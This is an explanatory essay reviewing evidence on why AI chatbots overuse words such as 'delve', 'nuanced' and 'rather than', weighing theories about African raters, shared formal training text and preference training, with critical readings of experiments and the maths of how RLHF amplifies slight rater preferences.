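In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote on X about an unsolicited email that contained the word "delve". According to the Nigerian news site Pulse, Graham disliked the word but said his real point was that it is "a sign that text was written by ChatGPT". Nigerians objected within days. TheCable, another Nigerian outlet, collected some of the posts, one of which called the word "normal regular parlance" in the country. The author Elnathan John complained that Nigerians had been made to learn a colonial language better than its owners, and were now told that nobody really said "delve".

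Chukwudera, in *Artificial Intelligence, Neocolonialism, and the Politics of the English Language*, explained why the word seemed ordinary. He wrote that almost every school year in Nigeria includes at least a week of vocabulary lessons. He argued that native speakers can prize simplicity because English developed around their lives, while someone who thinks partly in Igbo may need more elaborate English to say the same thing. He defended Nigerians' right to use the word, but he found AI prose "robotic and monotonous" and did not think that chatbots wrote like Nigerians.

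About a week after the first replies, Alex Hern published the *Guardian* article that linked ChatGPT's "delve" to African raters and Nigerian business English. Companies outsource rating to parts of the global south where "anglophonic knowledge workers are cheap to hire", in the words of a passage reprinted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024). The worker in that passage, however, is Mophat Okinyi, a former content moderator in Kenya, not Nigeria, and moderating disturbing text is a different job from choosing the better of two answers. Willison (2024), summarising the article two days after it appeared, was careful to write that Hern "theorizes" the link.

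In 2025, the Kenyan writer Marcus Olang published an essay about having a proposal returned with a request for "a more human touch", because it sounded like ChatGPT. Olang argued that ChatGPT writes like educated Kenyans, who learned their style for the Kenya Certificate of Primary Education. Pupils had 40 minutes for its English composition paper, and their result could determine which secondary school they went to. Teachers wanted a proverb at the start, a clear topic sentence in each paragraph and a conclusion that returned to the proverb. Pupils also memorised "wow words", writing "strode purposefully" instead of "walked".

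Olang traces this style to the English of colonial administrators, missionaries and headmasters. After independence it became a mark of class and a way into university and good jobs, so schools preserved it. Language models then learned from the same kind of formal books and documents. Olang's explanation does not involve raters, although readers could easily mistake the essay for support for Hern's.

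If chatbots write like Africans, there are at least three possible explanations. African raters may have used that style in the demonstrations that models imitate. They may have preferred it when rating models' responses. Or raters and models may both have learned it from the same formal texts, in which case the raters' nationality might make no difference.

**Raters may have written words like "delve" into the demonstrations themselves.** To test this, researchers would need the demonstrations, some information about who wrote them, and ideally two copies of a model trained on different writers' work. OpenAI has not released InstructGPT's demonstrations. They were mostly short, averaging 38 tokens (words or pieces of words) for questions that contractors made up and 88 for questions from customers. A contractor could use "delve" in an answer of that length, but would have little room for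 the style of a Kenyan exam essay.

*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) comes closest to a test. In March 2024, Scale AI shut workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan out of Remotasks, its platform for rating and similar work. Meta had released Llama 2 in July 2023 and released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, and so treats Llama 2 as tuned partly by Nigerian raters and Llama 3.1 as tuned without them.

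Chooi gave the base and tuned versions of both models the same sets of questions and counted how often each pair of neighbouring words appeared in the answers. The next step was to compare those counts with samples of Nigerian and American writing, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for no overlap:

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English |
|---|---|---|
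| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 0.6946 | 0.7128 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 0.7091 | 0.7224 |

Chooi concludes that tuning moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it, but this is true only relative to American English. Tuning moved Llama 2 further from both varieties, by 0.0033 from Nigerian English and 0.0066 from American, so the gap between the two distances widened slightly in Nigerian English's favour. For Llama 3.1, the gap narrowed by about half as much.

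A bigger problem is that both base models were closer to the Nigerian sample than to the American one before any training on rater preferences, although the web text they learned from is mostly American. This is probably because the samples differ in genre. Word pairs like "such as" and "should be" were typical of the Nigerian sample, and "i was" and "and then" of the American one, which looks like a difference between reports and stories. Chooi recognises this possibility but could find no better-matched samples. If genre does explain the result, Llama 2 may have moved towards formal writing in general.

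The best evidence for Chooi's theory comes from contractions. The tuned Llama 2 favoured "it is" and "is not", while the tuned Llama 3.1 favoured "it's a" and "it's not". Chooi connects Llama 2's formality to Nigeria, where people learn English mostly at school and formal English is a sign of education. Llama 3.1's contractions show that tuning does not always make models more formal. But Meta also changed other training data between the two models, and it may simply have wanted a friendlier chatbot. Not all young Nigerians write so formally, either. In a survey Chooi cites, 87 per cent of students at a Nigerian college used contractions in their writing.

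The word "delve" provides little evidence for the theory. It appeared about four times as often in the Nigerian sample as in the American one, but that ratio rests on five occurrences in some 400,000 word pairs. The tuned Llama 2 used it seven times, and the tuned Llama 3.1, supposedly free of Nigerian influence, used it 12 times in a similar amount of text. Chooi draws no conclusion from such small numbers, but suggests a more promising test for later work. Scale AI's shutdown affected Kenya but not the Philippines, so if raters pass on their English, Llama should have lost features of Kenyan English and kept those of Philippine English.

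To test whether raters from some countries prefer the words ChatGPT overuses, researchers can show the same pairs of answers to raters from different countries and compare their choices. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, ran a limited version with 201 participants in India, but the results were inconclusive. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, followed it with an experiment on raters from the global south. Neither study started with strong evidence that the words are typical of one country's English. In 2024, Juzek and Ward looked up 21 of the overused words, including "delve" and "intricate", in the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words from most of the varieties it covers. They did not find the words especially common in any variety. Ugwuanyi's count of online news also gives little support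 to the idea that the words belong to one country.

Juzek and Ward suggest another way raters could spread such words that does not depend on nationality. If badly paid raters in a hurry treat an impressive word as a sign of quality, the model learns to use it more. Juzek and Ward offer this as a hypothesis, and note that researchers cannot ethically reproduce those working conditions on ordinary research platforms.

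Olang's explanation is that everyone learned the style from the same texts. If so, the style should be present in the base model, or at least in its training text. An essay quoted by ayjay (2025), in *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?*, describes a Nigerian variant of this explanation, in which models trained on nearly the whole internet pick up usages from Nigeria, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations.

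Olang's theory doesn't fit the evidence on single words well. When Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT write scientific abstracts, "delves" appeared 183 times per million words, compared with 0.3 in medical abstracts from PubMed and 0.5 in Wikipedia. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what ChatGPT learned from, but no likely source uses the word nearly that often, so something after the base model's training probably made it more common. The theory better explains the broader habits Olang's essay describes, such as linking words, balanced sentences and points in threes. Those habits are common in formal prose everywhere, which also makes them hard to trace to Kenya.

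The theories may each be partly right. A base model may produce a formal answer because it was trained on a great deal of formal prose, and a rater who won a school place by writing that way may then mark it as the better one. Nobody can check this for the largest chatbots, because the companies don't say who did the rating. In *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce*, Wangari and Vaidyanathan report on workers in 39 African countries employed by outsourcing firms in the United States, Europe and Asia. Contracts often limit what these firms can disclose, and some firms did not fully comply with legal requests for data about their workers.

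The workforce also changes. Techsoma describes African workers on AI training platforms losing their access abruptly. Wang and colleagues began collecting ratings in about August 2024, five months after Scale AI closed Remotasks in Kenya and Nigeria. The closure may be why none of the general raters Scale AI supplied to them were in either country. Even if Hern's explanation was right for ChatGPT in 2024, it may not fit a chatbot released since.

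### Background and taste in style

The argument about Africa depends on the assumption that people from different backgrounds like different styles of answer. Many researchers have studied whether background predicts what people find offensive or which political views they favour, but far fewer have studied whether it predicts which styles they like.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is the largest study to come near the question. In it, 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compared 28 models in conversation. Age divided participants more than ethnicity or politics did. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. A model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55.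 In the same age groups in Britain, it ranked second and tenth.

Participants also judged "communication style", which covered language, tone, personality and the amount of detail. They distinguished it from competence, since one model ranked second for reasoning and eighth for style. But Petrova and colleagues do not report which features of the Mistral model's English, if any, older people disliked. Those participants might have objected to its tone, its facts or the length of its answers. The researchers did not test education.

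*HumT DumT* (2025) measured how human-like the tone of an answer was, so that "Hi! How can I help you?" scores higher than "State your query." People generally preferred the less human-like answers, except in greetings. Race, gender, age and familiarity with chatbots made no statistically significant difference to this preference in PRISM's data. This is some evidence against each group having its own taste in tone, at least among 1,500 people who all spoke English and had signed up for online studies.

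Country seems to matter more, although it is hard to say why. Among PRISM's 21 models, one of Mistral's rose seven places in the ranking when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in Africa, and one of Meta's fell seven places when they counted only those in Asia. Some of these changes may be chance, because they found that rankings based on samples of 100 people were very noisy. The models also differed in knowledge and in how often they refused to answer, as well as in style. Kirk and colleagues found that length, formatting, refusals and phrases such as "As an AI" together explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

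Researchers can also ask people what they want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that gender, education and cultural region were the most consistent predictors of the values people mentioned, while proficiency in English or another language was only occasionally a predictor. Men were slightly less likely than women to ask for politeness. However, such requests are a weak guide to ratings. Kirk and colleagues asked participants what mattered to them before they used the models, and the answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a model.

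None of these studies tests whether a person's first language, or the variety of English they grew up with, predicts whether they prefer formal or casual answers. Community Alignment has some of the data needed for such a test. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the typical participant completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so a researcher could separate a person's consistent preferences from a reaction to one topic. But only a third of the comparisons are in English, and the instructions steered participants towards subjects such as religion, family and politics, where they may have cared more about a model's opinion than its grammar.

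## Experiments on which wording raters prefer

In ordinary preference data, two answers usually differ in content, length and layout as well as wording, so it is hard to tell from a single choice which of these the rater liked. In a 2025 experiment, Juzek and Ward kept content and length nearly the same and changed mainly the words. One version had more of the words that Meta's Llama uses more often after tuning, and participants chose it 52.4 per cent of the time. A margin that small could be chance. If it is real, it could still matter, because preference training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

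### Finding the words

Juzek and Ward sampled 10,000 abstracts (the summaries that open scientific papers) from PubMed, a database of medical research. The abstracts were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. After dropping those under 40 words, they had 9,853 left. They cut each abstract in half and had the base and Instruct (tuned) versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, continue from the first half. Each version wrote more than two million words.

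They then counted how often each version used each word, treating "delve" and "delves" as the same word. These are some of the largest increases:

| Word | Base, uses per million words | Instruct, uses per million words | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,342% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 1,598% |

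The percentages are imprecise. A rate of 0.6 per million in a text of this size means one or two uses, so one more "nuanced" from the base model would have cut that word's increase by a third or more. "Radar" is on the list only because a few of the abstracts were about radar and Instruct stayed on that subject. But the general pattern is solid, since Instruct used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of those significantly more than the scientists had in the real second halves.

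Each word then got a score:

score = (Instruct rate − base rate) / base rate × 100 / 1,000

Each word's score is its percentage increase divided by 1,000 to keep the numbers short. "Nuanced" scores about 8.3, "revolutionize" about 1.2, and "of", which rose by 2 per cent, only 0.002. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores, so one "nuanced" adds about as much as seven uses of "revolutionize".

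Meta's tuning made these words more common, but the raters may not have been the cause. Meta had also trained Instruct to imitate example answers, respond safely and use software tools. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to make a model overuse words. Their 2024 study had measured how well Llama 2 could predict abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT. The base model predicted both about equally well, while the tuned model predicted ChatGPT's noticeably better. This also points to tuning, but doesn't show which stage was responsible.

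Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) are more cautious in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, a follow-up with six families of models. They acknowledge that comparing base and tuned models cannot separate the effect of example answers from that of preferences. Training on example answers made at least one word more common. *The One-Word Census* (2026) followed OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. When asked to pick a word, the base model never chose "serendipity". After training on example answers, the model chose it 14 per cent of the time, and the later stages, including preference training, cut this to 2 per cent.

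### Testing the words on raters

To make pairs for the experiment, Juzek and Ward had OpenAI's GPT-4o reduce 50 abstracts to keywords, then had Llama Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. They kept abstracts of 90 to 110 words that didn't contain "delve", "realm" or 19 other words that were already notorious signs of AI writing. For each set, they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one, and they used the 30 pairs with the widest gaps in score. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-scoring ones 1.7 points and 104 words.

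In such a pair, one version might read "These findings underscore the need for a nuanced approach" and the other "These findings show that doctors should consider each case". The same model wrote both versions, so participants weren't choosing between a person's prose and a machine's. The versions could still differ in other ways, such as sentence structure. Juzek and Ward looked for a pattern in these other differences and found no clear one, but could not rule one out.

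They recruited 400 people through Prolific from countries in the global south where English is official or widely used, hoping the group would resemble the people who rate answers for AI companies. Ninety per cent of the participants were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, and the average age across the group was 30. Each participant saw 20 of the pairs, plus five others that tested their attention or English.

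Juzek and Ward then excluded 187 people, or 46.8 per cent. Most had missed an instruction, hidden in the middle of an abstract, to click the left button. Others had answered too quickly or completed too few pairs. Exclusion rates like this are common in online research, and people who click at random would only have added noise. But if rushed raters do rely on impressive words, as Juzek and Ward suspect, the exclusions may have removed some of the people most likely to behave as real raters do when rushed.

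The remaining 213 participants gave 4,039 ratings, about 19 each, all on the same 30 pairs. Of these ratings, 52.4 per cent favoured the high-scoring version. If every rating were independent, as the simple test used here assumes, chance would produce a split this uneven less than one time in a hundred. However, one person's habits or one odd pair could affect many ratings.

Juzek and Ward therefore also fitted a mixed model, which allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gave the same average, 52.4 per cent, which they report as highly significant, with a z-value of 33.2. A z-value is the distance between an estimate and a reference point, measured in standard errors. Their reference point was zero, which would mean that nobody ever chose the high-scoring version. It should have been 50 per cent, an even split. Dividing 0.524 by 33.2 gives a standard error of about 0.016,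 so the result is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50 per cent. Chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in eight, and the true figure plausibly lies between about 49.3 and 55.5 per cent. A slight preference is more likely than not, but the experiment doesn't establish one.

Results also varied from pair to pair, typically by about 8 percentage points according to the mixed model, enough for the low-scoring version to have won a good number of pairs. Participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. Those figures fit the overall average if about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. Juzek and Ward noticed the difference only afterwards and want more data before drawing conclusions, but they suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out and put people off.

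This complicates their explanation of Llama's habits, because "nuanced" had the largest increase of any word, yet it is the one participants seem to have disliked. If Llama learned the word from raters, Meta's raters must have felt differently about it than the participants did, perhaps because they were working before it became a cliché. Otherwise, Llama learned it at another stage, such as training on example answers.

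### An earlier result for "delve"

People had reacted similarly to "delve" a year earlier. In their 2024 study, Juzek and Ward searched 26.7 million PubMed abstracts for words that had surged since 2020 for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT overused. They found 21, led by "delves", which had become about 68 times as common. They then had ChatGPT rewrite a set of abstracts twice, once with at least three of these words and once with none.

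In one pair, about spinal injuries, the first version begins "This study delves into" and the second "This study explores". The first also says the findings "surpass previous knowledge and highlight the advancements in comprehending" the subject, which is clumsy whatever a reader thinks of its individual words. The authors concluded that forcing words into a text could make it worse, and in 2025 they let Llama write freely and chose among the results.

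The 201 participants in India gave 607 ratings on the relevant pairs. When one version had "delve" in its first sentence, they chose the plain alternative about 58 per cent of the time, which was statistically significant. In the other pairs, they chose the version with the overused words about 51.7 per cent of the time. This is close to the 52.4 per cent in the later experiment but statistically indistinguishable from chance. A study needs about 3,400 independent ratings to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true preference of 52.4 per cent. This one had about 300 for those pairs, so it neither supports nor contradicts the later result.

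Juzek and Ward think that some participants recognised "delve" as a mark of ChatGPT. Real raters may do the same, and their preferences could then change from one model to the next. GPT-4o mini, a later OpenAI model, wrote "delves" 23 times per million words in abstracts, down from 183 for ChatGPT-3.5, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. Juzek and Ward list raters' reactions as one possible cause, along with deliberate changes by OpenAI and quirks of their own method.

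### How training could magnify a slight preference

Suppose that the 52.4 per cent is real. The usual formula linking reward scores to raters' choices is called the Bradley-Terry model. Working backwards through it gives the gap between the two texts' scores:

reward gap = ln(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.096

This is a small gap. What happens next depends on how hard the developer lets the model pursue reward. During preference training, developers usually subtract a penalty when the model moves away from the version it started as, because otherwise it may drift into strange text that happens to score well. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty, and training tries to maximize this quantity:

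average reward − β × average of ln(new probability of a text / its starting probability)

At the optimum, moving a little probability from text B to text A brings no further gain. For that to be true, reward − β × ln(new probability / starting probability) must have the same value for both texts. Rearranging gives the effect on the odds that the model writes A instead of B:

new odds = starting odds × e^(reward gap / β)

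For a gap of 0.096 and two texts that the model was equally likely to write at the start, the results are:

| β | Odds multiplied by | How often the model writes A when it writes one of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 0.02 | about 120 | over 99% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split. With a weaker penalty (a lower β) it exaggerates the split, because training rewards it for pleasing raters as often as possible, not for matching the proportions of their preferences. If 52 per cent of raters prefer one wording, a model trained with a weak enough penalty can use that wording almost every time. OpenAI reported a β of 0.02 for InstructGPT.

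The 120-fold figure for InstructGPT applies to whole texts, and the abstracts in each pair differed in many words, so it does not measure a change in preference for any single word. If ten words contributed equally to the gap, each would account for a factor of about 1.6 at β = 0.02, which is noticeable but far smaller than the 84-fold rise in "nuanced".

The calculation also assumes that the reward model learns the raters' preference perfectly. A reward model could easily miss a gap of 0.096 among all the other differences between answers, or it could exaggerate the gap. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined data in which, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. In a controlled test, reward models trained on such data favoured jargon much more than people did.

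Finally, the formula assumes that training reaches the optimum, and in practice developers stop well before that. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on 256,000 answers to about 31,000 requests, or about eight per request, which gives a model little chance to learn exactly how two similar texts compare. For the main version, OpenAI also mixed in ordinary web text to preserve the model's earlier abilities, and the formula doesn't account for the effect of that text.

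The formula also magnifies measurement errors. If the true preference is 49.3 per cent, the bottom of the plausible range, then at β = 0.02 the odds of the high-scoring text fall to a quarter of their original value. If it is 55.5 per cent, the top of the range, they rise about 60,000-fold. We therefore can't use Juzek and Ward's data to predict how far a model would move, or even in which direction. But the calculations do show why a preference too weak to notice in a single rating could shape a model's style.

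Very different mixes of raters can also produce the same small majority. If 4.8 per cent of people always picked the high-scoring version and everyone else guessed, the result would again be 52.4 per cent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes weak preferences, which developers can defend training on, from cases in which raters have no view and make one up on the spot. Such raters may respond to surface wording or to which answer comes first. Juzek and Ward randomized the order of the abstracts, but wording was what they varied, so some participants may have had no opinion about "underscore" until they had to choose. A reward model trained on their choices would treat all these cases alike.

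### Separating taste from instructions

Participants in the 2025 experiment received almost no guidelines, only an instruction to say which version "you overall prefer", an example, and a note that some items were hard. Their choices therefore reflect taste, including whatever they had learned at school or work about how science should sound, and can't show how a developer's instructions would have changed them.

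Some real projects give raters little more guidance than this. Lambert's instructions, for example, left wording almost entirely to the raters' taste. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that many projects underspecify how raters should judge answers, especially when the raters are experts, and rely on the reward model to learn the criteria from their choices. The experiment is a fair guide to projects like these, at least for scientific writing. It is less useful for projects with long rulebooks, because a rater whose guidelines penalize needless complexity might reject an abstract they would otherwise choose.

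The experiment also cannot show whether the preference is specific to one group, because all the participants came from the global south, with no comparison group from Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, location, dialect or the task itself explains the preference, but they point out that raters tend to be young and that most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. If age explains the preference, chatbots may be speeding up an ordinary change in language between generations.

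An experiment could separate raters' own tastes from the effect of guidelines by assigning the guidelines at random. Researchers would recruit raters from one pool and show them all the same pairs of answers, with the same facts in different wording. Some raters would see only Juzek and Ward's brief instructions, and their choices would show what people prefer with little guidance. Others would read guidelines asking for a professional tone or for plain, everyday words. Each rater would use only one set, because rules they had already read could still influence their choices. Random assignment should make the groups' tastes similar at the start, so a difference between their choices would be the effect of the guidelines.

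If the researchers recruited raters from several countries, they could also test whether detailed guidelines make the raters' choices more alike. About 400 independent ratings per group would probably be enough to detect a guideline that shifted choices by 10 percentage points. Detecting a shift of 2.4 points, the size of the preference in the 2025 experiment, would take about 6,800 ratings per group, and more if each person gave many ratings.

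The researchers could then train a copy of the same model on each group's choices and compare how the copies write. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) proposes a related test, in which developers add controlled amounts of a bias during training and check whether it appears in the model's behaviour.

Unless raters are randomly assigned to different instructions, it can be hard to separate the effect of even a brief instruction from the raters' own taste. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people in Britain and the United States pairs of answers in which one version had extra jargon or set out its points as a list. The participants' choices favoured lists more and jargon less than the choices in the training data did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature stands out more when it is the main difference between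 two answers. But they had also told participants to pay close attention to "content and formatting" and to justify each choice in detail. The mention of formatting may have made people notice lists, and having to justify a choice may have made jargon less attractive.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, came nearer to the missing experiment by changing what they asked raters about a set of answers. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in several ways, including correctly, with factual errors, and in the English of a learner who makes mistakes in spelling or grammar. The judges were 377 crowd workers in the United States, 20 experts with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and two AI judges, one of them GPT-4. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a higher number means more wins. These are the ratings for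 answers of about 100 words:

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Spelling errors | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 |
| Grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |

Crowd workers rated bad grammar about as harshly as major factual errors, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Experts given the same instructions rated false answers much lower than ungrammatical ones, so the choice of rater made a large difference. But the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Some of the learner's sentences were also hard to follow ("get with plenty sleep"), so a low rating for grammar was not always a matter of taste.

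Wu and Aji then replaced the single overall choice with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. This made GPT-4 much better at marking down factual errors, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' ratings. Written instructions may therefore affect an AI judge more than they affect a person. However, the separate questions were meant to improve accuracy, and a rater who can't spot a false claim may still be able to follow a rule about tone.

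*JudgmentBench* (2026) compares two ways of having people judge outputs whose quality the researchers had deliberately varied. Raters either scored the outputs against a detailed rubric written by experts or chose the better of two. When choosing between two, raters picked the better output 66.9 per cent of the time, which was more reliable than scoring with the rubric, and took a median of 1.9 minutes rather than 4.7. More detailed instructions evidently do not always bring raters closer to what the instructions' writers had in mind. But about two-thirds of the simple comparisons' advantage over guessing was associated with length, so raters may have chosen some outputs partly because they were longer.

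## What preference records and reward models favour

Public preference datasets contain hundreds of thousands of choices, far more than any experiment. Researchers can search them for a word or construction and check whether answers that contain it win more often. But nobody matched the answers in each pair as Juzek and Ward matched theirs, so a feature that often appears in winning answers may not be the reason they win.

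The most detailed study of this kind concerns the phrase "rather than". In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) asked why papers in their own field, natural language processing, had so many contrasts such as "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". The phrase appeared 0.13 times per thousand words in papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in papers from 2026. "Instead of", which means much the same, became less common. GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, used "rather than" about twice per thousand words when it wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The researchers suspected that models had learned the habit from preference data.

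### An odds ratio for a phrase

Zamaraeva and colleagues searched four open datasets. AI judges had picked the winners in UltraFeedback (61,000 pairs) and the Tülu 3 mixture (270,000). Human raters had picked them in HelpSteer2 (7,000) and HelpSteer3 (22,000), the NVIDIA dataset whose guidelines use small grammatical errors only to break ties. For each pair, the researchers recorded whether each answer contained the phrase, and then fitted a model of this form:

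ln(odds that A wins) = a × (phrase in A − phrase in B) + b × (ln length of A − ln length of B)

"Phrase in A" is 1 if answer A contains "rather than" and 0 if it doesn't. When both answers contain the phrase, or neither does, the first term is zero, so only pairs where one answer contains it help estimate a. The second term adjusts for length, because a longer answer is more likely to contain any given phrase and tends to win whether or not it does. The odds ratio is e^a. With an odds ratio of 1.37, an answer with the phrase beats an equally long answer without it about 58 per cent of the time.

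| Construction | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) | UltraFeedback (AI judge) | Tülu 3 (AI judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| not only … but | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| X, not Y | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| not X but Y | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| instead of | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

People favoured "rather than" more than the AI judges did, and UltraFeedback's judge, GPT-4, showed no preference either way. But the datasets also differ in their questions and answers, so the gap may not come from the judges. Tülu 3's ratio of 1.09 is about as small as the 52.4 per cent preference in Juzek and Ward's experiment, which is equivalent to an odds ratio of 1.10.

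The figures for "instead of" fit poorly with the theory that raters caused the rise of "rather than". HelpSteer3's raters favoured both phrases, but only "rather than" became more common in papers. The raters may simply have liked answers that draw distinctions. "Freeze the bread rather than refrigerating it" gives a user more advice than "Freeze the bread", so a rater could reasonably prefer it.

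### One sentence in three versions

To isolate the clause, Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences with "rather than" from real papers and made two more versions of each. One left out the clause, and the other replaced it with a clause of about the same length that made no contrast. A made-up set would look like this:

- Original: "Freeze the bread rather than refrigerating it."
- Shortened: "Freeze the bread."
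- Control: "Freeze the bread as soon as possible."

Four open reward models from one series, Skywork-Reward-V2, then scored every version. These are the average differences:

| Reward model | Original minus shortened | Control minus shortened | Original minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 |

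The control clause alone accounted for between 54 and 70 per cent of the gain, so much of the apparent preference for "rather than" was a preference for more text. The remaining preference is still sizeable. If the scores follow the usual formula for preference data, the original has a 56 per cent chance of beating the control when it leads by 0.26, and a 76 per cent chance when it leads by 1.13. Differences in how positive the sentences sounded did not explain the remaining preference.

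Even so, the test can't show that the reward models favour contrast itself. Each sentence had only one control clause, written by the AI model Claude Opus 5.5, and the original clause may have suited the sentence better. Among sentences from 2019, only two of the four models clearly scored the original higher than the control.

### An instruction about honesty that changed grammar

UltraFeedback also contains a randomized experiment on written instructions. When its makers had models write the 256,000 answers, they gave each model a principle to follow, such as helpfulness or honesty, and chose the principle at random. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared the answers written under each principle with those written under "helpfulness", allowing for the model, the source of the question and the length of the answer. An odds ratio here measures how much more likely an answer was to contain the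 construction:

| Construction | Honesty | Stating a confidence level | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 1.15 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| not X but Y | 1.34 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| instead of | 1.13 | 0.79 | 1.07 |
| not only … but | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Models told to be honest used "not X but Y" more and "not only … but" much less. The researchers interpret this as a shift from amplifying claims to correcting them. A general instruction about a virtue can evidently change a model's grammar, but the more specific instruction to state a confidence level did not increase any of these constructions.

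The figure for "not X but Y" may be too high, because the researchers searched for word patterns that also match sentences like "I'm not certain, but it may be safe", which doesn't contrast two alternatives. A model told to be honest would probably write more sentences like that. When GPT-6-sol checked a sample of matches from papers, it judged 84 per cent of those from 2026 and 58 per cent of those from 2019 to be genuine, but the error rate in chatbot answers could differ. The fall in "not only … but" is more reliable, since nearly all the matches for that pattern were genuine.

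The models that wrote the answers received the principles, while the judge that later scored those answers had separate instructions, including a scale for honesty. The experiment is therefore evidence about how instructions affect the models that write answers. Rater guidelines would have to work less directly, by changing which answers raters prefer and so what a model learns. The models also date from 2023, and newer ones may respond differently.

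### Preference training without the habit

If raters' choices caused the habit, preference training should make "rather than" more common. Zamaraeva and colleagues checked this with Tülu 3 8B, a small open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Each copy wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of 100 real ones, half from 2019 and half from 2026. After dropping papers for which any model's text was unusable, the researchers found these rates per thousand words:

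| Writer | Sources from 2019 | Sources from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real authors | 0.07 | 1.11 |
| Tülu 3 after training on example answers | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Tülu 3 after preference training | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Tülu 3 after a final stage on tasks with checkable answers | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The phrase was no more common at the end of training than after training on example answers, even though Tülu 3's preference data slightly favour it. The test would have clearly shown a sevenfold rise like the one in real papers, but it could have missed a small change. Each copy's first drafts contained only 21 to 26 uses, so a 9 per cent rise would have added about two.

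Among recent commercial models, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol used the phrase in every paper they wrote, and three Claude models used it in nearly every paper. GPT-4o, from 2024, used it about as rarely as writers did in 2019. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the companies' preference data and training objectives are the cause, but neither is public, so outside researchers can't repeat the Tülu 3 comparison on those models.

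It is also unclear which uses a developer should remove. Two of the researchers, both experienced reviewers and highly proficient non-native speakers of English, marked 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate without knowing which papers they came from. Almost none of the uses from 2019 annoyed either of them. In a sample from 2026, 11.5 per cent of uses annoyed one and 8.3 per cent annoyed the other, so a ban on the phrase would mostly remove uses that neither minded. Of the 116 uses from 2026 that annoyed at least one of them, only 13 annoyed both.

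Annoying uses tended to praise one option and disparage the other more strongly than legitimate uses did. Disavowals, in which authors decline to make a stronger claim for their own work, also annoyed readers. In one set of papers, disavowals annoyed one reader 52 per cent of the time and the other 21 per cent, compared with 9 and 5 per cent for other uses. Claude's revisions contained more disavowals than its first drafts, perhaps because an AI reviewer had criticised the drafts.

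Repetition may explain why raters like a phrase that annoys reviewers. Suppose each use has an 11.5 per cent chance of annoying a reader. The average paper from 2026 has eight, so the chance that at least one annoys the reader is:

1 − (1 − 0.115)^8 ≈ 62%

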